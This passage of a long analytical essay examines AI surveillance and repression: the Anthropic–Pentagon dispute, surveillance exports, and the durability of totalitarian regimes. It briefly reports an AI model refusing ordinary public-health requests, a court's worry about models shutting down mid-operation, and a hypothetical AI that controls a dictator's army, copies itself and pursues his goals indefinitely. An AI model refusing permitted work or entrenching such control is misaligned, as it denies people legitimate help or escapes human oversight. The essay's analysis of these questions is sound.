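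London's routine scans of passers-by would be hard to justify under the EU's exceptions, which cover only serious crimes or threats and require approval for each use. Britain limits such scans mainly through policies that the police write themselves and courts review when somebody sues.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set a limit that the law didn't. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence but not the mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of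 them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic told the department that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent such surveillance. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei gave the example of the government buying records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also said Claude wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

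The department denied that it wanted to do either thing. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* also reports that the Pentagon didn't intend to use Claude for those purposes. The department objected to a supplier having a say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power".

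The Pentagon's position rests on a reasonable principle. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an army can't ask its suppliers for permission during a war. But the Pentagon and Anthropic could both oppose illegal surveillance and still disagree about what the law allows. For example, if software built a profile of every American from purchased records, the department's lawyers could call it lawful while Anthropic called it mass surveillance.

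Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth applied the label, which normally goes to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

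OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. The company agreed to let its technology be used for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Critics replied that the agreement mostly restated existing law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and in early March the company announced a revision. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban explicitly included tracking people with commercially acquired data.

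On paper, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to the surveillance limit it had refused Anthropic. The word "intentionally" leaves room for an analyst to collect information about Americans while looking for foreigners. OpenAI said it would run the models on its own cloud systems and keep security-cleared staff involved, which might help it notice a breach of the limit.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations. It reasoned that one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

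Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and exceeded its powers under the law it used. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that any one of these grounds would have been enough. The government's written case was a four-page memo, mostly supporting a claim about secret access to Claude that the government later dropped. Lin also pointed out that days before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger, he had threatened to declare it essential to national security.

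A month later the Washington court ruled the other way by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that they didn't matter under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

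The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access a model the Pentagon was already running, while the appeals court worried about what the company might build into a model before delivering it. The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the rest of the government can still use it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

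On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling extends a law against hostile foreigners so that it could apply to any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured presidents.

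Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said again on television that day that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. According to the court record, the two restrictions left in the negotiations were narrower than that.

Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about the whole population. Lin protected a company's right to criticise the government, and she wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

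### Whether a refusal lasts

Anthropic's limit was a contract term that it had no technical means of enforcing. The version of Claude built for government recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or directly observe how the department used the model. If officials had broken the agreement, the company would probably have found out only if somebody told it.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, which is harder for a customer to bypass. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Such refusals could stop an illegal surveillance programme, but they could also interrupt legitimate work.

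Neither kind of limit helps much if the government can use another supplier. One company's refusal does little without a law that binds its rivals. As a hypothetical example, suppose five companies can do a job and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, so the government has a 67 per cent chance of finding a supplier. With ten companies, that chance rises to 89 per cent.

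When companies refused to sell surveillance technology in the past, customers could turn to other suppliers. After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, IBM stopped selling general face recognition software, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. Police forces kept using products from other firms, and the Japanese company NEC supplies the face recognition in ICE's app. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian's sources said the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon instead. Companies also change their minds, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance.

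Narrow surveillance is especially hard for a supplier to block because it doesn't need the best model. Dwarkesh's estimate of the cost of processing footage from every American camera used the price of a cheap model. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see what it does or cut off access. A supplier's refusal would matter more if the government needed abilities that only two or three companies had, as in the stronger claim about far more capable AI.

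The refusal still had some effect. It made public a disagreement about bulk data that the two sides had been discussing by email, and OpenAI revised its own agreement within days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Those employees work for firms that could replace Anthropic. A government that wants surveillance software needs people like them to build and maintain it, and they can refuse too, although the government would need far fewer of them if it used an open model that already works.

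Anthropic could also afford a fight. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still went public in November 2026, valued at almost $2 trillion. A small firm that sells only to police departments would risk bankruptcy in a similar fight.

### Who controls the institutions

Critics of the narrow claim can use all of this to argue that institutions decide the outcome. Amsterdam gave up its welfare software, and a judge blocked the transfer of tax records. On this view, the chain usually breaks at link 3 or 4 in democracies, because officials there can't lawfully punish people for their opinions.

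Defenders of the argument can accept both examples and still worry about who controls the institutions. If institutions are all that separates a camera network in London from one in Moscow, whoever captures them gets a working surveillance system on the first day. A new government would only have to change the watchlist, because it would inherit the cameras, linked records and trained staff, whereas the Stasi took decades to build.

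Suppose a court, a legislature and a supplier each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop an abuse. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one party gains control of all three, the total risk rises to about 5.8 per cent, nearly all of it from that shared control. Halving each institution's own failure rate would reduce the total only to 5.1 per cent. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that keeping institutions independent of one another can matter more than improving each one.

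Amodei proposes several limits for democracies, some of which would survive capture better than others. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with judges holding an "off switch", but this works only while the judges are independent. He also wants anyone facing adverse government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This would help someone fighting a deportation order, but not someone who doesn't know he is on a watchlist.

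His proposal to stop the government buying bulk data would give more lasting protection. A later government could repeal the ban, but it could get records from the years of the ban only if brokers had kept them. The ban wouldn't cover data the state collects itself, such as tax and health records, so it would also need strict rules on sharing and deletion. Sania and colleagues recommend both.

Poland had a partial version of this problem, with spyware instead of AI. Under the Law and Justice party, Polish security services used Pegasus, a program that takes over phones, on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. One was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's 2019 election campaign. Courts had to authorise the surveillance, but judges later said nobody had told them what the program could do. Law and Justice lost its majority in 2023 anyway, and the new government published the number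 of targets and began investigating the people responsible.

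## What happens when governments import surveillance systems

Most governments buy at least some of their surveillance tools abroad, as Poland did when it bought Pegasus from an Israeli company. These sales offer a way to test the two sides of the argument. If the technology determines the outcome, governments that buy a surveillance system should become more repressive regardless of their institutions. The same product should do harm in one country and little in another if the outcome depends on institutions.

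A third possibility is that a government decides on a crackdown first and buys cameras as part of it. Buyers would then become more repressive even if the cameras never worked, which complicates the test.

### Who buys, and when

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) identified 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. They started with the sources behind a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then searched company websites and news reports for more deals. Chinese firms made 250 of the sales and American firms 215.

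Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought the most, averaging 18.2 purchases each against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But the autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China (2.2 deals on average against 1.6) and less from the United States (0.8 against 2.4). Beraja and colleagues used trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots, as a comparison. They estimate that being an autocracy or weak democracy makes a country 22 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, and they find no such pattern in American sales.

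Autocracies and weak democracies also tend to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, much as police within China buy face recognition after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, they were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it that year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to about 19 points when all controls are included. Mature democracies didn't buy more in years of unrest. The autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons in those years, which suggests that the surveillance purchases were part of a wider effort to stay in control.

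### Elections after the purchase

Beraja and colleagues then compared the quality of elections in 2005–2007 and around 2020, using an index that covers factors including harassment of the opposition and media bias. Across 46 autocracies and weak democracies, an increase of one standard deviation in purchases from China during unrest was associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 points, which is large given that the index has a standard deviation of about 0.7 across countries. As the critics would predict, there was no consistent decline in 45 mature democracies. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar but less certain decline in the autocracies and weak democracies, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese products.

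Heavy buyers were also less likely to become democracies. Only one of the 21 countries that bought more than the median during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. But there were only six transitions, and if they had been spread at random across the 44 countries, the heavy buyers would have had one or none about 11 per cent of the time.

Governments choose whether to buy surveillance systems, rather than being assigned them at random as in an experiment, so these results could appear even if the systems had no effect. Suppose 20 of 40 governments plan to tighten control, and elections get worse in 80 per cent of those countries and 20 per cent of the others, whether or not they buy cameras. If 15 of the governments planning to tighten control buy cameras, and only five of the others do, elections will get worse in 13 of the 20 countries that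 buy and seven of the 20 that don't. Beraja and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's move towards greater control.

### Huawei's customers

Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to an experiment. They studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, as follows:

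1. They took experts' ratings of digital repression in each buyer country for at least five years before it received Huawei's technology.
2. A statistical model used countries without Huawei projects to predict how the buyer's ratings would have changed if it hadn't bought anything.
3. They treated the gap between the prediction and the actual ratings as the effect of the purchase.

In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring increased by 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online content increased by about 10 per cent of that gap. Democracies showed no clear change, except that some with weak courts, media and civil society were more likely to shut down the internet or monitor social media. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, gives India as an example.

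Surveillance equipment seems to help governments do more of what their institutions already allow. Repression grew in autocracies after they bought the equipment but not in democracies, so neither the technology nor a country's institutions alone can explain these results.

The method can account for trends that began before the purchase, but it can't easily separate the equipment's effects from those of a decision to crack down made in the same year. Most of the money went to communications networks, not specifically to AI. A government can shut down the internet without using AI or identifying anyone, so only the results for monitoring and arrests are closely relevant to the narrow claim. Carter and Carter left open whether the equipment prevents protests or coups, and didn't measure how many enforcers a ruler needs.

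### Owning a system and using it

A sale doesn't prove that the buyer can operate the product. In the latest edition of his index, Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, found that at least 97 of 179 countries were using AI and big data for public surveillance:

| Type of system | Countries |
|---|---|
| Face recognition in public places | 78 |
| "Smart" policing | 69 |
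| "Smart city" or "safe city" platforms, which link cameras to a control centre | 64 |
| Social media surveillance | 38 |

The index leaves out private premises and automated border gates at airports, and it doesn't separate legitimate uses from abuse. It records whether a government has a type of system, not how much of the population the system covers. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, criticised the 2019 edition for misjudging how much different countries used the technology. Feldstein corrected parts of that edition in response.

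Feldstein's 2021 book *The Rise of Digital Repression* describes governments that imported surveillance systems and then struggled to use them. Face recognition requires good photographs, working cameras and trained staff, while an internet shutdown mainly requires phone companies to obey an order. A weak state may therefore find it easier to shut down the internet for everyone than to identify its opponents.

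### Three camera programmes

FPRI's *Don’t Blame China for the Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Africa* (2021) argues that researchers should examine each importing country separately before blaming Chinese technology for repression. Uganda, Ecuador and Serbia all bought camera systems from Huawei, with different results.

| | Kampala | Ecuador | Belgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | About 5,000 cameras with face recognition | About 4,300 cameras by 2019 | 1,000 cameras planned in 2019 |
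| Operator | Police | Emergency service | Interior ministry |
| Use against opponents | Police traced suspects after protests | Intelligence agency received footage | Police say face recognition is off |
| Crime | More convictions reported | Murders fell, then rose sharply | Unclear |

Uganda began installing its cameras in July 2018, after gunmen killed a member of parliament and a senior police officer. According to Reuters' *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*, police promised the cameras would cut violent crime, while the opposition feared police would use them against demonstrators. Nation's *Across East Africa, Big Brother is watching your every move* describes 11 monitoring centres and a $30 million data hub at police headquarters. But BusinessLive's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019)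 quotes Herbert Karugaba, a former police investigator, as saying the police were poorly paid and had little training in investigation.

The opposition's fear proved justified. In November 2020, police arrested the presidential candidate Bobi Wine, and at least 54 people died in the unrest that followed. Police then confirmed that they were using the cameras to trace suspects, and said they had arrested more than 800 people. As in Moscow, the cameras were more useful after a protest than before it, though police didn't establish how many of the arrests depended on face recognition.

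The effect on crime is harder to judge. In *Effect of Police Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Urban Crime and Violence*, Kyakulumbye, Waiswa and colleagues set out to compare Kampala with Jinja, an area without cameras. They report more investigations, convictions and recovered vehicles, but give no figure for crime itself. Their comparison of 2018 with 2020 and 2021 also includes the covid lockdowns, which could have changed crime with or without cameras.

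Suppliers' own figures need similar caution. The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* reports that Huawei said regional crime had fallen by 46 per cent in neighbouring Kenya. But The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, cites a report that found crime increased after the cameras arrived in Nairobi and Mombasa.

Huawei and CEIEC, a Chinese state company, built Ecuador's surveillance network, ECU-911, which dates from 2011. The system created a great deal of work instead of saving it. The New York Times reported in 2019 that its 16 monitoring centres employed more than 3,000 people. If staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people, 3,000 staff would put about 714 on duty at a time, or one for every six cameras, though they also handled emergency calls. The newspaper also reported that the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of harassing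 opponents of President Rafael Correa, received the footage too.

Lenín Moreno, who succeeded Correa in 2017, closed the intelligence agency the next year but kept the cameras, so their political use could change while the equipment stayed the same. Ecuador's murder rate fell by more than half between 2011 and 2017, then rose to about 45 per 100,000 people in 2023 as drug gangs fought one another. The cameras were there throughout, so they can't account for much of both the fall and the rise.

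In Belgrade, campaigners led by the SHARE Foundation opposed face recognition from the start. The data protection commissioner found the interior ministry's risk assessment inadequate, and the government withdrew draft laws on biometric surveillance in 2021 and 2022. But the ministry kept its cameras, and outsiders can't easily check that the face recognition is off.

Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian police had also used equipment from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock the phones of journalists and activists, and that the authorities had installed spyware on some of the phones. Critics of the narrow claim can point out that public pressure held back face recognition, but defenders can reply that it did not stop the police from reading activists' messages. Even so, huge anti-government protests continued in Serbia in 2025.

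### The market in 2026

Researchers at the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese surveillance systems, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). According to iAfrica, Nigeria spent $470 million on 10,000 cameras, and loans from Chinese banks often finance such purchases. The institute's researchers found no real evidence that the systems reduce crime.

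Nigeria therefore paid about $47,000 per camera. If that price includes the network and control rooms, as such packages usually do, the AI may be only a small part of the total cost. At Dwarkesh's price of $315 a year, $47,000 would pay for a model to process one camera's footage for 149 years. Cheaper AI alone will do little to make such a system affordable for a poor government.

Chinese companies have many competitors. Beraja and colleagues found 158 Chinese and 124 German deals for "smart city" systems up to 2021. Russia sells surveillance software abroad, although Global Voices reports that up to 80 per cent of the cameras used in Russia in 2024 were Chinese products sold under Russian brands. Iran has bought internet filtering equipment from China and a face recognition system, FindFace, from Russia.

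Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, covers social media monitoring, face recognition, phone extraction, mass interception and spyware. It finds abuses in both democracies and autocracies, and argues that some technologies are so intrusive by design that nobody should use them. It blames the technology more than Carter and Carter do. But because the report collects examples of abuse, it can't show how often a purchase leads to abuse.

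### Depending on a foreign supplier

A supplier can refuse to serve a ruler who abuses its products. After Amnesty's report, Cellebrite said in February 2025 that it had stopped some customers in Serbia from using its technology. But buyers can switch suppliers. Amnesty reported in 2025 that Pakistan had first filtered its internet with technology from the Canadian company Sandvine and later switched to a system from the Chinese company Geedge Networks.

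The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes Geedge's product as a commercial version of China's Great Firewall, the system that filters the country's internet. The paper calls for stricter American export controls. These could have some effect even on Chinese systems, since Amnesty found that the Chinese system in Pakistan also used American hardware and French software. But the controls would be more likely to raise costs and cause delays than to stop a determined buyer, who could look for substitutes.

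A supplier can also get access to a ruler's secrets. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for and built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. A president who lets a foreign company install his police network has to consider whether that company's government could read his own messages.

But a foreign supplier can be a great help to a ruler with few skilled staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Ugandan security officials had failed to get into Bobi Wine's encrypted messages with spyware until Huawei engineers helped them. Huawei denied the report. Carter and Carter, who cite it, suggest that the company may offer such support because many of its customers can't operate the tools alone.

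With foreign engineers, a ruler could also avoid having to reward scarce specialists heavily for their loyalty. Each engineer has much less bargaining power when the company can send replacements from abroad, and the engineers have no troops to lead in a coup. The ruler needs the help of fewer of his own citizens, but he depends on the company and the government behind it.

That help may not keep him in power. Huawei engineers reportedly also helped Zambia's security forces track and arrest critics of President Edgar Lungu. Huawei denied this too. But Lungu lost the August 2021 election and handed over power.

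## How long such control could last

Edgar Lungu had governed Zambia for six and a half years when he lost that election. Writers who call AI surveillance a catastrophic risk usually mean control that lasts much longer. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. If that potential is intact once the dystopia ends, he calls it a dark age.

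Brutal regimes can be short-lived. The Khmer Rouge governed Cambodia for less than four years and killed about a quarter of its people. Evidence that a regime is brutal therefore doesn't support link 7, the claim that the arrangement lasts.

### How the worst regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examines this question in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He focuses on totalitarian regimes, which try to remake how people think and behave. He regards ordinary dictatorships as already quite durable.

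The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and fell because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao died in power, and their successors reversed some of their policies. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev. He began moderate reforms but lost control of them, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

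Caplan attributes the end of these systems to new leaders who were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices of totalitarian rule, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects the explanation that the systems didn't work, because Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were better. A regime can cut itself off from comparisons with freer countries, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its neighbours and becomes easier to conquer. Caplan most fears a totalitarian world government because it would have no neighbours.

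He admits he has few cases to learn from and treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. He also overstates his point about Germany when he writes that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition. Army officers nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, although Germany was losing the war by then.

### Two estimates of the risk

Caplan put a 5 per cent probability on a world totalitarian government emerging within the next 1,000 years and then lasting for 1,000 years or more. He also said how the figure would change under certain conditions:

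| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries makes by far the largest difference. If the last two rows were the only possibilities, the overall 5 per cent would imply about a 20 per cent chance that one government comes to rule the world.

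Surveillance isn't among the conditions. Caplan thought it would help a regime root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". He pointed out that after Stalin's death, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the real danger to such a regime came from party members who secretly doubted it.

Stephen Clare gave a much lower figure in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 article for a charity that advises people on careers that do good. He made a rough estimate for about the next century by multiplying three guesses:

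1. There is a 25 per cent chance that technology, particularly AI, makes it possible to entrench a regime indefinitely.
2. If so, there is a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group tries.
3. If they try, there is a 5 per cent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product of these figures is about 0.3 per cent. Clare set the last one low because such a ruler would have to solve hard technical problems and anticipate centuries of social change, and because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

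The two estimates differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. If each of the next ten centuries carried an independent 0.3 per cent risk, the total would be about 3 per cent, which isn't far from Caplan's 5 per cent. The risks wouldn't be independent, though, because a technology invented in one century would still exist in the next. Caplan and Clare also had different events in mind. Caplan's estimate requires a world government, while Clare's scenarios include a regime that permanently controls one large country.

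Benjamin Hilton's earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article gave another reason for a lower figure, that most long-lasting totalitarianism wouldn't be perpetual. This is a weak objection to Caplan, who required it to last only 1,000 years.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. David Althaus, who has written about the danger of malevolent leaders, quoted the figure in Clare's article as about 1 in 30,000 when he replied to it. The article now gives a figure about a hundred times higher. 80,000 Hours says it updated the article after readers' comments, which may explain the change. Althaus put the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control some part of humanity's future indefinitely considerably higher, perhaps above 1 per cent. He also doubted that other countries would unite against such a regime, since autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan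 did.

### War, revolt and succession

Clare names three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the death or departure of a leader. Narrow surveillance affects some of these much more than others.

AI surveillance does little to protect a ruler from foreign armies. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, and Tanzania's army removed Idi Amin in Uganda the same year. Software that reads messages might have caught some spies for either regime, but it wouldn't have stopped the invasions. A ruler who fears invasion gets far more protection from nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

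Surveillance helps rulers most against resistance, because it lets them break up groups before they grow. But people with no record of dissent can still protest in large numbers in the same week, as they did in China in 2022 and in Iran in 2025.

Succession is harder to assess. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. A ruler's death therefore rarely ends a dictatorship, though the next ruler may run a milder one, as happened after Stalin and Mao.

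A defender of the narrow claim could argue that Caplan wrote before a party could have software read its officials' messages for 20 years and promote only those who never express a doubt. But Mao knew enough about Deng to purge him twice, and still let him live. Khrushchev had helped carry out Stalin's purges, so his record would have looked excellent. Gorbachev was 54 when he took over. Messages that an official writes at 40 are poor evidence of what he will do at that age, once he has no superior to please.

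Surveillance files can make a succession more dangerous. When Stalin died in March 1953, his former secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, took charge of the security forces again. His colleagues feared him and had him arrested in June, and he was shot in December.

A reliable lie detector would affect how long such control could last more than additional cameras would, because a party could use it to test each candidate for the leadership. It would count as narrow AI, but nobody has shown that one works well enough to identify a determined liar among senior party officials.

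Arguments that such control could last forever mostly assume much more capable AI. Clare imagines a dictator who gives an AI system control of the army, the surveillance network and the country's cyber defences, with orders to pursue his goals after his death. The system would keep many copies of itself and use error correction to stop those goals from drifting. To hold a country for centuries, it would have to deal with unforeseen wars, famines and inventions, which is far from a bounded task. Clare's other main route to permanent rule, in which one state uses advanced AI to outpace every rival's military research, also needs general ability. Caplan's remaining worries, such as drugs that make people docile and treatments that keep a dictator alive, concern biology.

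### Whether digital repression keeps regimes in power

The best available test of link 7 is Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright's *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), which compares many dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. It uses experts' yearly ratings of how far each government censored, monitored or shut down social media, filtered or shut down the internet, and promoted social media of its own. In that period 41 regimes collapsed, not counting those that foreign armies toppled, a rate of about 3.7 per cent a year.

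In a comparison between regimes, an extra unit of digital repression, slightly more than a standard deviation, was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction equal to a third of the usual risk. But when the same regime was followed over time, increases in its digital repression were associated with almost no change in its risk.

The difference between the two results suggests a problem with the first. Governments with money and competent officials tend to survive anyway, and they can also afford more technology. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income per head and each state's digital capacity, but those measures can't capture everything that makes a state strong. Comparing a regime with its own past removes any advantage it had all along, and most of the apparent benefit of technology disappeared in that comparison. The first result was also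 no longer statistically significant when they used two other standard methods.

The second result doesn't prove that digital repression is useless, though. Governments often tighten censorship when they are already in trouble, which would hide a real benefit. Forty-one collapses are also too few to detect a small effect.

Digital repression did seem to reduce protest. When a regime's digital repression rating rose by one unit, its chance of facing a protest that year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a usual 58 per cent. A government can have fewer protests without lasting noticeably longer, because protest is only one of the things that bring governments down. Between 2001 and 2017, protests toppled 23 per cent of the dictatorships that fell, elections about as many, and coups 9 per cent. Before 2001, coups had toppled about a third and protests 16 per cent, so surveillance of the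 public now addresses a more common cause of collapse than it used to.

Where digital repression increased, torture and political killing tended to increase too, perhaps because better information helped the police identify whom to seize. This is evidence against the idea that better digital tools would make a state less violent.

These figures stop in 2017, before cheap language models, and the ratings count internet shutdowns, which involve no AI. Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2025) covers 2005 to 2024 and rates a state's capacity separately from its actual repression, so researchers could use it to repeat the test for more recent years. The separation is useful because some technologically advanced autocracies seldom repress people covertly, while some backward ones do it far more, as Ildar Daminov notes in a comparison of 83 non-democratic regimes.

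### What surveillance costs the state

Surveillance can also shorten a regime's life if it makes the country poorer or gives its enemies something to steal. The Stasi offers evidence about the economic harm. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) studied whether parts of East Germany with more informers did worse after reunification. A simple comparison could mislead because the Stasi might have recruited more heavily in places that were already troubled, so they compared areas on either side of district borders. The districts' Stasi offices recruited at different rates, and the researchers used those differences to predict how many informers each area had.

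For years after the Stasi was gone, people in areas that had had more informers trusted other people and institutions less. These areas also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and fewer self-employed people. IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, which describes an earlier version of the research, suggests one reason is that it is hard to run a business if you don't trust your customers and suppliers. It also reports fewer patents in heavily watched counties, and estimates that electoral turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying.

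The effect on turnout is modest, and all these outcomes date from after East Germany ceased to exist. They show that informers damaged the society, but they can't show that the Stasi hastened East Germany's collapse. Cameras may also do less harm of this kind than informers, as the experiment with Chinese students suggested.

Still, a small loss of growth adds up over decades. If surveillance cut a country's growth from 2.5 to 2 per cent a year, its economy would be about 22 per cent smaller after 50 years than it would otherwise have been. The ruler would have less to spend on police and soldiers, and neighbouring countries would pull ahead. Caplan expects closed regimes to lose eventually by falling behind in this way.

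Stolen data is a more immediate danger. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what they said were Shanghai police records on a billion people for ten bitcoins, then worth about $200,000. Journalists phoned people listed in a sample and confirmed some of the details. According to security researchers, the database had been open for more than a year to anyone who found its address. Three years earlier, the Chinese face recognition company SenseNets had left exposed a database that tracked the movements of more than 2.5 million people.

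Such records can expose the enforcers as well as the public. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a hacker group opposed to Alexander Lukashenko, broke into the systems of Belarus's interior ministry. They said they had taken passport data, recordings of tapped phone calls and the names of police informers. In Russia, corrupt insiders sell phone and travel records. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used such records to identify the security officers who had followed Alexei Navalny before his poisoning.

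Foreign governments want the data too. In 2024 American officials said that hackers linked to China had got into telephone companies' networks and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. An enemy with such access can learn which of its spies are under suspicion.

None of these breaches brought down a government, and Lukashenko was still in power four years after the breach of his ministry's files. Breaches matter more for a regime that faces war, because an invader could use a single store of everyone's movements to locate its generals.

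### From a yearly risk to a lifespan

A small reduction in a regime's yearly risk of collapse can add decades to its expected life. If the risk p stays the same every year, half of all such regimes would have fallen after ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − p) years. This half-life is about 23 years at a yearly risk of 3 per cent and about 69 years at 1 per cent.

The collapse figures in Frantz and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much surveillance could contribute. The table starts from their 3.7 per cent and removes causes of collapse one after another. It assumes that a regime saved from one cause doesn't become more likely to fall to another, which may overstate the benefit to the ruler.

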